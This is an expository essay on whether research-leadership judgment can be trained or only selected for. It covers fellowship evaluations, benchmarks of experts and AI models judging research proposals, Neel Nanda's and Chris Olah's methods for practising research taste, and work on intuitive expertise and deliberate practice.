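# Can research-leadership judgment be trained, or only selected for?

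## What research leads decide, and how training differs from selection

A research lead sets the direction of a research group and answers for its choice of problems. In a university this is usually a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who heads a laboratory or holds its grant. In companies and independent institutes, team leads and founders do much the same work. A funder who is short of research leads can pay to develop them through fellowships, mentoring and courses, or pay to find and support people who already have the judgment the role requires. How the funder should divide its money depends on whether that judgment grows with practice and feedback or is mostly a trait few people have, and those who run research disagree about this.

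Funders spend large sums on both training people and searching for them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, has paid for postdoctoral fellowships since the 1970s in the hope that fellows will become independent investigators. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of a fellowship at about $120,000 over two years. Spending on search is more visible in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to the field in 2026, including $160 million for a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also reports that the funder sees more promising projects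 than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders through talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for successful referrals.

Selecting research leads and training them both require experienced people, who are scarce. According to Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, working out what project is missing and headhunting someone to run it takes much more staff time than judging applications as they arrive. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that very few people can do this work. In late 2025, MATS, a programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with mentors, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It heard that organisations lack senior people to supervise newcomers, and that each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality drops.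 Training new research leads, if it is possible, therefore depends on the time of existing ones.

### The parts of the job

Research leadership has at least seven parts: choosing problems, designing experiments that settle a question, deciding when to stop, judging people, managing a group, raising money, and keeping conviction when results are bad. Researchers use "research taste" to mean judgment about the open-ended choices, such as which problem, experiment or anomaly deserves time. The parts differ in their feedback loops, meaning how a decision leads to clear evidence of whether it was right, and how long that takes. At this stage it is only a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, that people learn a part of the job more easily when feedback on it is quick, frequent and fairly clear.

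On that view, experimental design should be the easiest part to learn. In computational fields, researchers can discover within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, and a busy researcher may run dozens of experiments a year. Laboratory work with animals or cell cultures is slower, but researchers still learn that a control has failed long before anyone knows whether the project was worth doing.

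Choosing problems is at the other end, where feedback is slow. Some of these choices are small, but the most important is the choice of a research agenda, which is a connected set of problems, with a reason for working on them and a plan of attack, that can occupy a group for years. A lead who commits to a new agenda every four years will see seven or eight outcomes in a thirty-year career, and luck, rivals and poor execution will make it harder to tell from each one whether the choice was good. Choosing an agenda therefore looks like the part of research taste that is hardest to learn by trial and error. But a lead can also learn from other people's projects, or ask a mentor for an opinion long before the results are in, so slow feedback makes learning harder but not impossible.

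Decisions to stop a project pose a different problem because the evidence is one-sided. A lead who continues a doomed project eventually sees it fail, but one who abandons a good project doesn't find out unless another group finishes it. Judging people is similar, because leads mostly don't see what rejected candidates go on to do. Even accepted candidates take time to assess. The organisations that MATS interviewed complained that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who performs well only under close supervision.

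People who manage a group get faster feedback, through missed deadlines, complaints and resignations. Much of the skill also carries over from other kinds of work. In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety for MATS and concluded that management and communication skills are fairly easy to develop, whereas nobody has a formula for producing or identifying people who originate new agendas. Yet few scientists are trained even in management. *The Research Guide* (2026) cites a randomized trial of research mentoring in which only 21% of the mentors reported any earlier mentoring training. Poor management in laboratories is therefore weak evidence that scientists cannot learn to manage.

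Grant applicants get a decision within months, often with written comments, and can apply again. This should make fundraising learnable, though applicants learn only what reviewers like. Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, studied an award for postdoctoral researchers about to start their own laboratories. The average success rate was 20.8%, but for resubmitted applications it was 35.9%. Applicants may have learned from the reviews, or those with encouraging scores may have been more likely to resubmit. Nearly all the evidence on research leadership has this same ambiguity between learning and selection.

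Conviction may be the hardest part of research-leadership judgment to train, because a sound idea that needs another year can look the same as one that will never work to the people working on it. Temperament plausibly matters more here than practice.

A person can have some of the seven parts without the others. Several of the people yams and colleagues interviewed thought that those with vision and taste tend to be less willing to compromise. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring, makes the related point that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. So evidence that a course improves one part, such as running meetings or planning a budget, is not evidence that it improves the choice of problems.

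### Selection effect and training effect

Programmes that hope to produce research leads usually advertise their graduates' later careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats MATS's report that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. The review also notes that many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A programme that selective would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing.

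Two things are mixed together in such a record. The selection effect is the part of a group's later success that comes from who got in. The training effect is the part that the same people would not have had without the programme, mentor or course. Write Y(1) for a person's chance of becoming a research lead after the programme, and Y(0) for that same person's chance without it. Nobody can observe both for one individual. For groups, taking averages, the gap splits as follows:

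graduates' success rate − rejected applicants' success rate = [Y(1) − Y(0), among graduates] + [Y(0) among graduates − Y(0) among rejected applicants]

The first bracket is the training effect and the second is the selection effect. An alumni list supplies only the average of Y(1) among graduates, one of the three quantities needed. For instance, *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* found that 30% of the people who won an NIH postdoctoral fellowship in 1992–94 later received a major independent grant. A reader cannot tell whether 30% is a good result without knowing how many of them would have received such a grant without the fellowship.

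An example with invented numbers shows how much can hang on this. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places. Of the graduates, 40% become research leads, while only 10% of all applicants do. The tempting conclusion is that the programme adds 30 points. But suppose that among the 50 people who just missed admission, 30% become leads anyway. Those people resemble the last few admitted far more than they resemble the average applicant, so the training effect near the cutoff is about 10 points. (This assumes that graduates who barely got in do as well as graduates in general. If only 35% of them become leads, the effect is 5 points.)

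If the 10 points hold for everyone admitted, 15 of the 20 graduates who became research leads would have done so without the programme, so the programme added 5. At $100,000 per place, also an invented figure, the cost is $250,000 per lead on the alumni list but $1 million per additional lead.

If the training effect is small, a funder may still value the programme for sorting candidates, but there would be a reason to sort them for less money. Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed proposed doing this through four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

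Real comparisons of winners and losers are often harder to interpret than the invented one. Schmidt and colleagues found that 89.8% of people who won the K99/R00 award between 2007 and 2017 later applied to the NIH as PI for a research project grant, which they treat as a sign of independence. The figure was 55.9% for applicants whose proposals were scored but not funded, and 47.7% for those whose proposals reviewers ranked too low to discuss. If the reviewers' ranking strongly predicted who would become a PI, the two unfunded groups would probably differ by more than about eight points, so it is hard to attribute the winners' whole lead to selection. But the lead doesn't show that the winners learned anything, because the award includes up to three years of research money once the winner has secured a faculty job, which gives universities a reason to hire that person regardless of judgment.

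### Four ways to tell them apart

The cleanest design is a lottery, in which a programme with more good applicants than places draws names at random. Winners and losers then differ only by chance at the start, so any later gap between them estimates the effect of training. But if 40% of winners and 30% of losers succeeded, a study would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

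A cutoff comparison suits a programme that scores its applicants and admits from the top down. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so comparing them is close to comparing the winners and losers of a lottery. The result applies only to borderline candidates, and it is valid only if the score determines who is admitted. Heggeness and colleagues concluded that a cutoff comparison was invalid for the NIH postdoctoral fellowships, because staff also weighed their institute's priorities and about one application in eight received a decision out of line with its rank.

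People can also leave a study after the cutoff has sorted them, which can reintroduce a selection effect. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared narrow winners of NIH grants with near misses. The near misses averaged $0.29 million less in NIH funding over the next five years but went on to perform better. Failure may have motivated them. It may also have driven the less determined out of science, leaving a more select group than the winners.

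In a matched comparison, analysts pair each participant with a non-participant who has a similar score, degree, age and year of application. This removes recorded differences, but anything selectors noticed and did not write down still affects the estimate and can be mistaken for an effect of training.

Heggeness and colleagues used this method on NIH fellowship applicants from 1996 to 2008. Among all 27,580 applicants, 19.2% of those who won a fellowship later received an R01 or equivalent, the NIH's main grant for independent investigators, against 8.8% of those who did not. Matching cut the 10.4-point gap to between 2.6 and 4.6 points, depending on which traits they matched. When they first trimmed the sample to make the groups more alike, matching on review score alone gave an estimate of 1.0 point, which chance could explain, and matching on the fullest set of traits gave 5.1 points.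 Most of the raw advantage therefore probably came from differences between winners and other applicants that existed before the award. The rest is the effect of the whole fellowship, including the money, the prestige and the practice at writing proposals, on winning later grants.

Before-and-after surveys are the cheapest and weakest way to evaluate a course. Participants rate their own skill or confidence at the start and end. The surveys can show whether participants valued the course and which sessions they found useless, but not what they would have learned in those months at their ordinary work, or whether greater confidence came with better judgment.

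### Three positions

Those who think this judgment is mostly learned cite researchers' accounts of how they acquired it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which is about handing research work to AI agents, argues that taste comes from seeing enough work up close. A doctoral student who spends weeks rebuilding someone else's baseline learns things about what can go wrong that reading the original paper does not teach. The 2026 paper warns that researchers who let agents do this work may never become able to set a direction. The argument is based on experience, not measurements, but it predicts that similar people given different apprenticeships should develop different judgment. It would also mean that good leads are scarce because good apprenticeships are scarce.

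The opposing view, which treats judgment as a trait, starts from the observation that many capable scientists spend decades in laboratories without ever originating an agenda that others want to follow. yams and colleagues write that some strong experimenters may never lead teams, and that a program with a ten-week research phase depends heavily on identifying talent, so MATS prefers applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there". Those applicants may have covered the 90 percent through years of study, however, which weakens the preference as evidence for the trait view. If the trait view is right, lottery winners should do no better than losers, and differences visible early in a career should persist.

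A third view is that research-leadership judgment depends on a trait that shows only with training. The same apprenticeship would then help a few people a great deal and most people little, so an average training effect of 10 points could come from a gain of 50 points for one person in five and nothing for the rest. Comparing people just above and just below a selection cutoff might miss this if those who gain most score well above it. A funder who held this view would select strictly and then train intensively, rather than treat selection and training as alternatives.

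Differences in research judgment can be stable without being innate. An adult's native language is very stable, though all of it is learned, and a scientist whose taste formed under a good doctoral supervisor might likewise keep that advantage for forty years. But some things people learn can't be taught in a course. yams and colleagues hold that by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time reasoning about it, ideally in conversation with experts, who have little time to spare. If research judgment in general works that way, a funder could get nothing from paying for a course, even though the judgment is learned.

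## Can good research judgment be measured? Experts and AI models comparing proposals

An evaluator needs a way to measure research judgment to show that a course improved it, or that a panel picked people who already had it. Careers are a slow measure, and they depend on money and luck as well as judgment. A quicker method is to show researchers two project proposals and ask which is better. The evaluator can then compare their answers with those of other experts, or with how the projects turned out.

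In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do, so they first compared the researchers with each other to see how much they agree.

### How far researchers agree

An AI model wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 real proposals from a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic, and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 work backwards to questions that might have prompted them. They ended up with 45 questions. For each question, the model drafted 80 new proposals, and several rounds of sorting, mostly by AI models, cut the 80 to three.

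Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 remaining proposals. Four of them read each set of three. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and marked their confidence in the set as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before each member revised their own scores. Partners who have just talked tend to agree, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the two people in the other pair.

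| Preferences compared | Agreement with researchers in the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Final 92 pairs, estimated from scores drawn separately for each proposal | 77% |
| The 50 of those pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |

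Discussion raised agreement only where researchers ended up strongly confident, not overall, and the 68% figure comes from just 65 comparisons. Still, averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave only 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something beyond averaging.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, since a wide gap suggests a clear case. They limited each proposal to ten pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences that count as right answers. The team tested its filters on the same data it used to estimate agreement, so agreement might be below 77% on new proposals.

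Agreement of 53% is barely above the 50% expected by chance, so one researcher's unfiltered preference is almost no help in predicting another's. This gives a programme such as MATS, which tests applicants' research taste, a reason not to mark answers by any single expert's opinion.

Expert taste may still be real. The sorting had removed 77 of every 80 proposals, so the researchers were choosing among proposals of similar quality. Differences are harder to detect once a selection has removed most of the variation, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Researchers would presumably agree more about a mixture of good and hopeless proposals.

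They also worked fast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by cause, and in 17% of them one researcher had misread the text. More time would fix the misreadings, but it would do less about the 23% that came from different expectations of what would work, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

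### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to p of about 0.62. That judgment would be noisy but useful, since a majority vote of five such researchers would be right about 72% of the time. But the formula also gives 53% if p is 0.38, meaning researchers are wrong more often than right, so we can't distinguish the two cases from agreement alone. And if researchers' errors are not independent, because they have all read the same papers and admire the same laboratories, they can agree strongly and still be wrong.

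The same caution applies to the AI models' scores, which measure how well the models predict researchers' preferences. Of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched those preferences 60% of the time, and most were close to chance. Fable 5 matched 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. When both proposals came from the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

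The gap between 60% and 77% also overstates the humans' advantage, because they had a discussion and the models did not. Replying to comments on *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

### Tests against outcomes

This problem can be avoided in machine learning, where papers often report how several methods scored on the same standard tests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned such results into a prediction task, which is to say which of two described ideas performed better. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five of them judged each of 45 difficult pairs, on topics close to their own work.

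The majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also picked the best performer on each topic after the answers were known, and together these people were right for 60.0%. That score is not a sign of skill, because if five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

The experts agreed with each other slightly more than they would have by chance. An individual's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. Their shared tendencies did not help them predict which idea would do better. One of these may have been a preference for sophisticated methods, since they often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one. But they spent only nine minutes on each pair, and a lead choosing a project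 would normally take longer.

One study found that senior experts predicted experimental results no better than junior ones, which suggests that this kind of judgment may not grow with experience. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives and psychological nudges would change people's effort at a simple task. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Accuracy did not correlate with academic rank, citations, field or experience with the type of experiment.

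Years in the job did not produce better forecasts of this kind. One possible reason is that academics seldom write down a forecast and score it later, so they may have gained experience without feedback. Forecasting tournaments exist partly to provide that feedback. Another possible reason is that predicting how hard people will work for a given reward has little to do with choosing what to study.

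In management research, senior people did beat chance at guessing how highly ranked a journal a study had appeared in. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to read short descriptions of published studies and guess which of four journal tiers had accepted each one. The descriptions gave the research question and theory but not the methods or results. Excluding ties, the group's majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

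That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a journal's tier reflects other editors' decisions. Editors who can predict those decisions may simply know their colleagues. Gong and colleagues also cite earlier findings that neither career stage nor editorial experience makes reviewers' judgments more reliable.

Experimental design has faster feedback than any of this, and the results are clearer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight AI research problems and measured how much computing time a researcher needed to reach a given score. The researcher, human or AI, only proposed experiments and interpreted results, while a separate AI model wrote and ran the code. Each of 24 human experts attempted a problem in their own area, and the best attempt on each problem served as the standard.

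Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model in the TASTE paper, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its predecessors had been far behind, but frontier models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

People kept one advantage, in accounting for random variation in scores. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated a run. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half or more, though with only four problems this could be chance. A lead who chooses problems works without a scoring method all the time, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test problem choice.

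### Models that learn from examples

Wen and colleagues compared their experts with an AI system built on GPT-4.1. Before training, the model's accuracy was about chance. They trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with the right answers and gave it a tool for finding related papers. Its accuracy rose to 77% on 1,585 new pairs. It reached 64.4% on the 45 pairs that the experts judged and 63.6% on unpublished ideas. Gong and colleagues got a similar result using 4,479 labelled descriptions. Their best model placed 59.2% of the management studies in the right tier, well ahead of the editors.

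The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), used citations. It drew 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had many more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and predicted which paper had more citations. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, it saw each pair in both orders and scored only if it chose the right paper both times.

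The strongest model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training. Gains were roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the training data added about the same number of points. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the model reached 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. A version trained only on computer science also improved in fields it had not trained on, from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Training on citations also made the model better at telling which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores.

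So titles and abstracts contain information that predicts what a field will value, and some of that information carries over between fields. A model may not need special training to detect it, since GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 81.6% on the main test without any.

Whether this amounts to research taste depends on what citations measure. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citations reflect author and laboratory visibility, journal prestige and personal networks more than the quality of the work. Tong and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection by testing 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member. Training still helped, so author fame cannot explain the whole gain.

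Two difficulties remain. Abstracts usually report results, so the model was judging finished work, whereas a lead has to choose before there are any results. Citations also reflect what a field took up, so someone who can predict them may be good at joining a growing topic early, but the leads whom funders find hardest to replace are those who start work on topics that others are neglecting. Such a person could score poorly on a citation-based measure of taste for ten years.

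Proposing good ideas is also different from recognising them. Tong and colleagues used their trained judge to train a second model to propose research ideas, and its ideas beat the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. But three AI models decided the winners, and nobody carried out the ideas. AI judges are not reliable enough to settle whether the ideas were better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings, and when choosing between two ideas, the judges agreed with the experts only 53% to 61% of the time.

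Two papers from autumn 2026 tested proposals in other ways. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025. They compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with papers that researchers in those fields published in 2026, measuring how much of the papers' content, such as the problem and the approach, also appeared in the proposals. This overlap was 18% of the overlap among the human papers themselves. The models readily found the topics, but seldom the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use.

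Experts who rated the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper. Zhong and colleagues ran this check because a proposal that nobody has thought of might be a better one. The models included small or older ones such as Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 18% probably understates what the best current models can do.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Each model read seven new papers, proposed five small follow-up experiments for each, and ranked them. Other AI models then attempted all 415 experiments, including the low-ranked ones that a human lead would have dropped.

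AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The proposing models' first choices were the most valuable of the five more often than random picks would be, but Kanke could not show that they were better than whichever experiment the model wrote down first. The models produced worthwhile experiments but did not demonstrate skill at choosing among them. None of them had received the kind of training that Tong and colleagues used, so the result does not rule out that the skill can be learned.

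### From thousands of pairs to a few dozen projects

The training results count against the idea that success in research is too unpredictable for anyone to learn from past cases. They also weaken the claim that good judgment must be a rare gift, at least for comparisons between two written descriptions. They don't show that a person could learn the same thing in the same way. A lead may see only a few dozen projects from start to finish, and comparing all 720,341 pairs at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person about 1,500 working days. The models had also learned from a large amount of text before this training began.

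However, a person learns much more from each case. The models learned only from being marked right or wrong, while a doctoral student can see why an experiment failed, ask a supervisor what she had expected, and change one thing to see whether it matters. This may make up for some of the difference in the number of cases, but we can't learn how much from experiments on AI models.

After the same training, the smallest model in one family reached 61.9% and the largest reached 81.5%. This is only an analogy, but if people differ in a similar way, training and selection would both matter.

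A model can learn one person's taste from fewer examples. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with a general model of what the field of quantum algorithms values, then adjusted it to each of seven researchers in the field with only 15 comparisons. The adjusted models captured sharply different tastes, including cases where two researchers preferred opposite proposals from the same pair.

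*TIGER* (2026) trained a separate model on each of two PhD students' ratings. The models predicted their own student's preferences about 77% and 80% of the time, and the other student's about 75% of the time. So the two students shared much of their taste, and a smaller part was personal.

If individual preferences are this predictable, some of the disagreement between researchers behind the 53% in TASTE probably reflects stable differences in preference rather than carelessness. This predictability also suggests how an apprentice who already knows a field might come to share a mentor's taste after seeing a modest number of the mentor's choices, though the apprentice would also pick up the mentor's mistakes.

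Learning to predict which projects will succeed requires seeing many outcomes, though perhaps not more than one person could study. Experts spent nine minutes on each pair, and at that pace a person could work through the 6,000 training pairs that Wen and colleagues used in about 900 hours, or less than six months of full-time work. Wen and colleagues gave the answers to these pairs to the AI system but not to the experts it beat, so nobody knows how much the experts would have improved with the same practice.

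## Neel Nanda's method for learning research taste

Neel Nanda has written the fullest account by an alignment research lead of how to practise research judgment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside AI models, and he has mentored junior researchers through MATS. In May 2025 he argued that research taste is largely learned, though talent plays an important part, and that people can learn it faster than they usually do.

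### Four ingredients and how to practise them

Nanda thinks research taste has four ingredients. The first is intuition, the quick sense that an idea is promising or that a result looks wrong. The second is a conceptual framework, an understanding of the subject good enough to reason about why an experiment would work or fail. The third is a strategic picture of the field, including which problems matter and what others have tried. The fourth is conviction, enough belief in a direction to keep going through setbacks.

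People can learn much of the framework and the strategic picture from papers and conversations with experts. Nanda thinks conviction depends more on personality, and he warns that people usually become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are any good. His method focuses mostly on intuition, which takes practice.

Nanda compares a new researcher's intuition to an untrained neural network, which performs poorly at first and improves by processing many varied examples. Feedback on projects is slow, so researchers get few examples. A learner therefore has to find more of them or learn more from each one.

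Mentors are the best source of extra examples. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the learner predicts the answer and the reasons for it. If the mentor disagrees, the learner tries to find out what they missed or didn't know. The learner then puts the mentor's reasoning into their own words and asks what is missing. Nanda considers this paraphrasing one of his most effective ways of learning from people. A learner can also guess a paper's methods and results before reading them, although published papers are a biased sample of what researchers tried.

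To learn more from their own projects, learners write down what they expect to happen and why before they start. After the project, they hold a post-mortem and ask whether the outcome was due to luck, execution or judgment. Nanda advises beginners to start with skills that have fast feedback, such as running and interpreting experiments, and to rely on others to choose the problem. In a longer guide from September 2025, he suggests projects of one to five days, followed by sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, learners hold a post-mortem and switch projects unless the work is going very well.

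Some of these ideas appeared earlier in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which starts from the same shortage of feedback. In one exercise, a researcher lists some ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ones they still disagree about after reflection. The researcher gets far more ratings than real results this way, though the ratings are less reliable.

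Another exercise uses other people's results. Someone who often brainstorms may have a hundred ideas for each one they try, and other groups will eventually publish some of the rest. This can be painful, but it lets the researcher compare the results with what they expected without running the experiments themselves. Olah also suggests listing the ways one's own research community has been wrong in recent years, and making the strongest case for a neighbouring school with different taste.

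That exercise partly protects against mentors' mistakes. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, replied to Olah that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice now.

### How many outcomes a researcher sees

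A rough calculation shows how much the length of the feedback loop matters. Suppose a researcher works 240 days a year, makes one decision at a time, and learns whether it was right before making the next. Suppose also that they want to know whether their judgment is any better than guessing. If they are in fact right 65% of the time, they need about 70 outcomes to have a good chance of finding out:

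n ≈ [(1.645 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.48) / 0.15]² ≈ 67

(This allows a 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for a good judge, and an 80% chance of recognising a good one.)

| Time to an outcome | Example | Outcomes per year | Time to see 70 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | Design of an experiment | 120 | 7 months |
| Two months | Choice of a small project | 6 | 12 years |
| Two years | Choice of an agenda | 0.5 | 140 years |

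Researchers can test their instincts about experiments within a year, but they will never learn from their own record whether they are good at choosing agendas. Watching other people helps because it gives them more outcomes to learn from. A supervisor with ten people, each working on two-month projects, sees 70 outcomes in 14 months, and a funder following 20 groups with two-year agendas sees 70 in seven years.

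The calculation treats each outcome as only right or wrong. A careful post-mortem can reveal more, such as which assumption was false, but its explanation for a failure is still a guess. With one outcome every two years, a researcher could believe a wrong explanation for a long time.

Learning to choose agendas therefore depends on mentors' opinions, other people's agendas, and whatever skill carries over from smaller decisions. Nanda thinks a good deal carries over, because good judgment is a fairly general skill and improving one part of taste often improves the others. His method relies heavily on this assumption, since beginners mostly practice on decisions with fast feedback.

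### When experience produces sound intuition

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they mostly agreed about when to trust intuition. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in a situation brings to mind what a person has learned from similar ones. It is reliable only if the situation contains cues that predict what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions. Stock prices and long-range political events offer almost no such cues, so people who forecast them become more confident without becoming more skilled.

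Choosing research problems seems to lie somewhere in between. Tong and colleagues trained AI models to predict citations from titles and abstracts, so there are cues, at least to what a field will value. But researchers lack quick, clear feedback.

Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians. That expertise may not extend to choosing problems, since Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are expert at only some parts of their work. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman adds that finance professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and can then become overconfident about long-term ones.

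This is a strong reason to doubt that taste is as general as Nanda believes. A researcher who has designed 500 good experiments may have learned little about choosing an agenda, and may not realise it. But the same review also gives funders reason to doubt selection, since it lists college admissions officers and personnel selectors among the experienced professionals who perform poorly.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a research lead who assigns her best people to the ideas she likes will tend to see those ideas succeed.

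Nanda's written predictions should expose some of this overconfidence, though they may not cure it. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein also describe research that is more encouraging for Nanda. Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests were positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases, identified the cues they were using, and turned those cues into a course for new nurses. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So experts can sometimes put into words a judgment that seems impossible to explain, as Nanda's paraphrasing and Olah's advice to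 interview other researchers both assume. But Kahneman and Klein don't report how much the course improved anyone's judgment, and nurses get blood test results far sooner than research leads find out whether they were right.

The other finding comes from Lewis Goldberg, who in 1970 asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests and built a statistical model of how each clinician used the scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same rule every time. An apprentice who learns a mentor's general approach and applies it more consistently might likewise do better than the mentor. The apprentice would avoid the mentor's random errors but still share any consistent biases.

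### How much of the difference between people is due to practice

Kahneman and Klein accept that some people learn faster than others even in good conditions. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much this matters. In 1993 Anders Ericsson and two colleagues compared violinists of different standards. By age 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800, and the least accomplished for about 4,600. Ericsson called this work deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance, and argued that it, rather than innate talent, could largely account for differences in skill. If the same were true of research, funders would have little reason to search for talent.

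Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the claim by pooling 88 studies. They took the correlation between people's hours of practice and their performance, and squared it to get the share of the variation in performance that practice explains. They later published a correction, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the corrected shares:

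| Domain | Variation explained by practice | Participants in the 2014 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 1,291 |
| Music | 23% | 1,259 |
| Sports | 20% | 2,633 |
| Education | 5% | 5,631 |
| Professions | 1% | 321 |
| All | 14% | 11,135 |

Research leadership is closest to the professions, but the figure for professions comes from only seven correlations and is very uncertain. The 2014 analysis also compared activities across all the domains, which is more informative. Practice explained 24% of the variation in highly predictable activities, such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency. This fits what Kahneman and Klein say about cues, and choosing an agenda is presumably nearer to the unpredictable end.

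In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), Ericsson and Harwell object that the 2014 analysis defined practice much more broadly than Ericsson did. Ericsson's *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* (2016), a comment on a later analysis of sports, defines effective practice as tasks that a teacher selects for the individual, with a clear goal and immediate, informative feedback. If the pooled studies mixed effective practice with ineffective practice, the 14% would understate the effect of the effective kind.

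The objection is reasonable, but Ericsson applied it so strictly that little evidence was left. Hambrick and colleagues report that he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had earlier used to argue for deliberate practice. They also show that he was inconsistent in his writings about whether a teacher has to design the practice. A double-blind repeat of the violin study found a substantial effect of practice, though considerably smaller than in the original. The violinists in the repeat thought practice designed by a teacher was less relevant to their improvement than practising alone.

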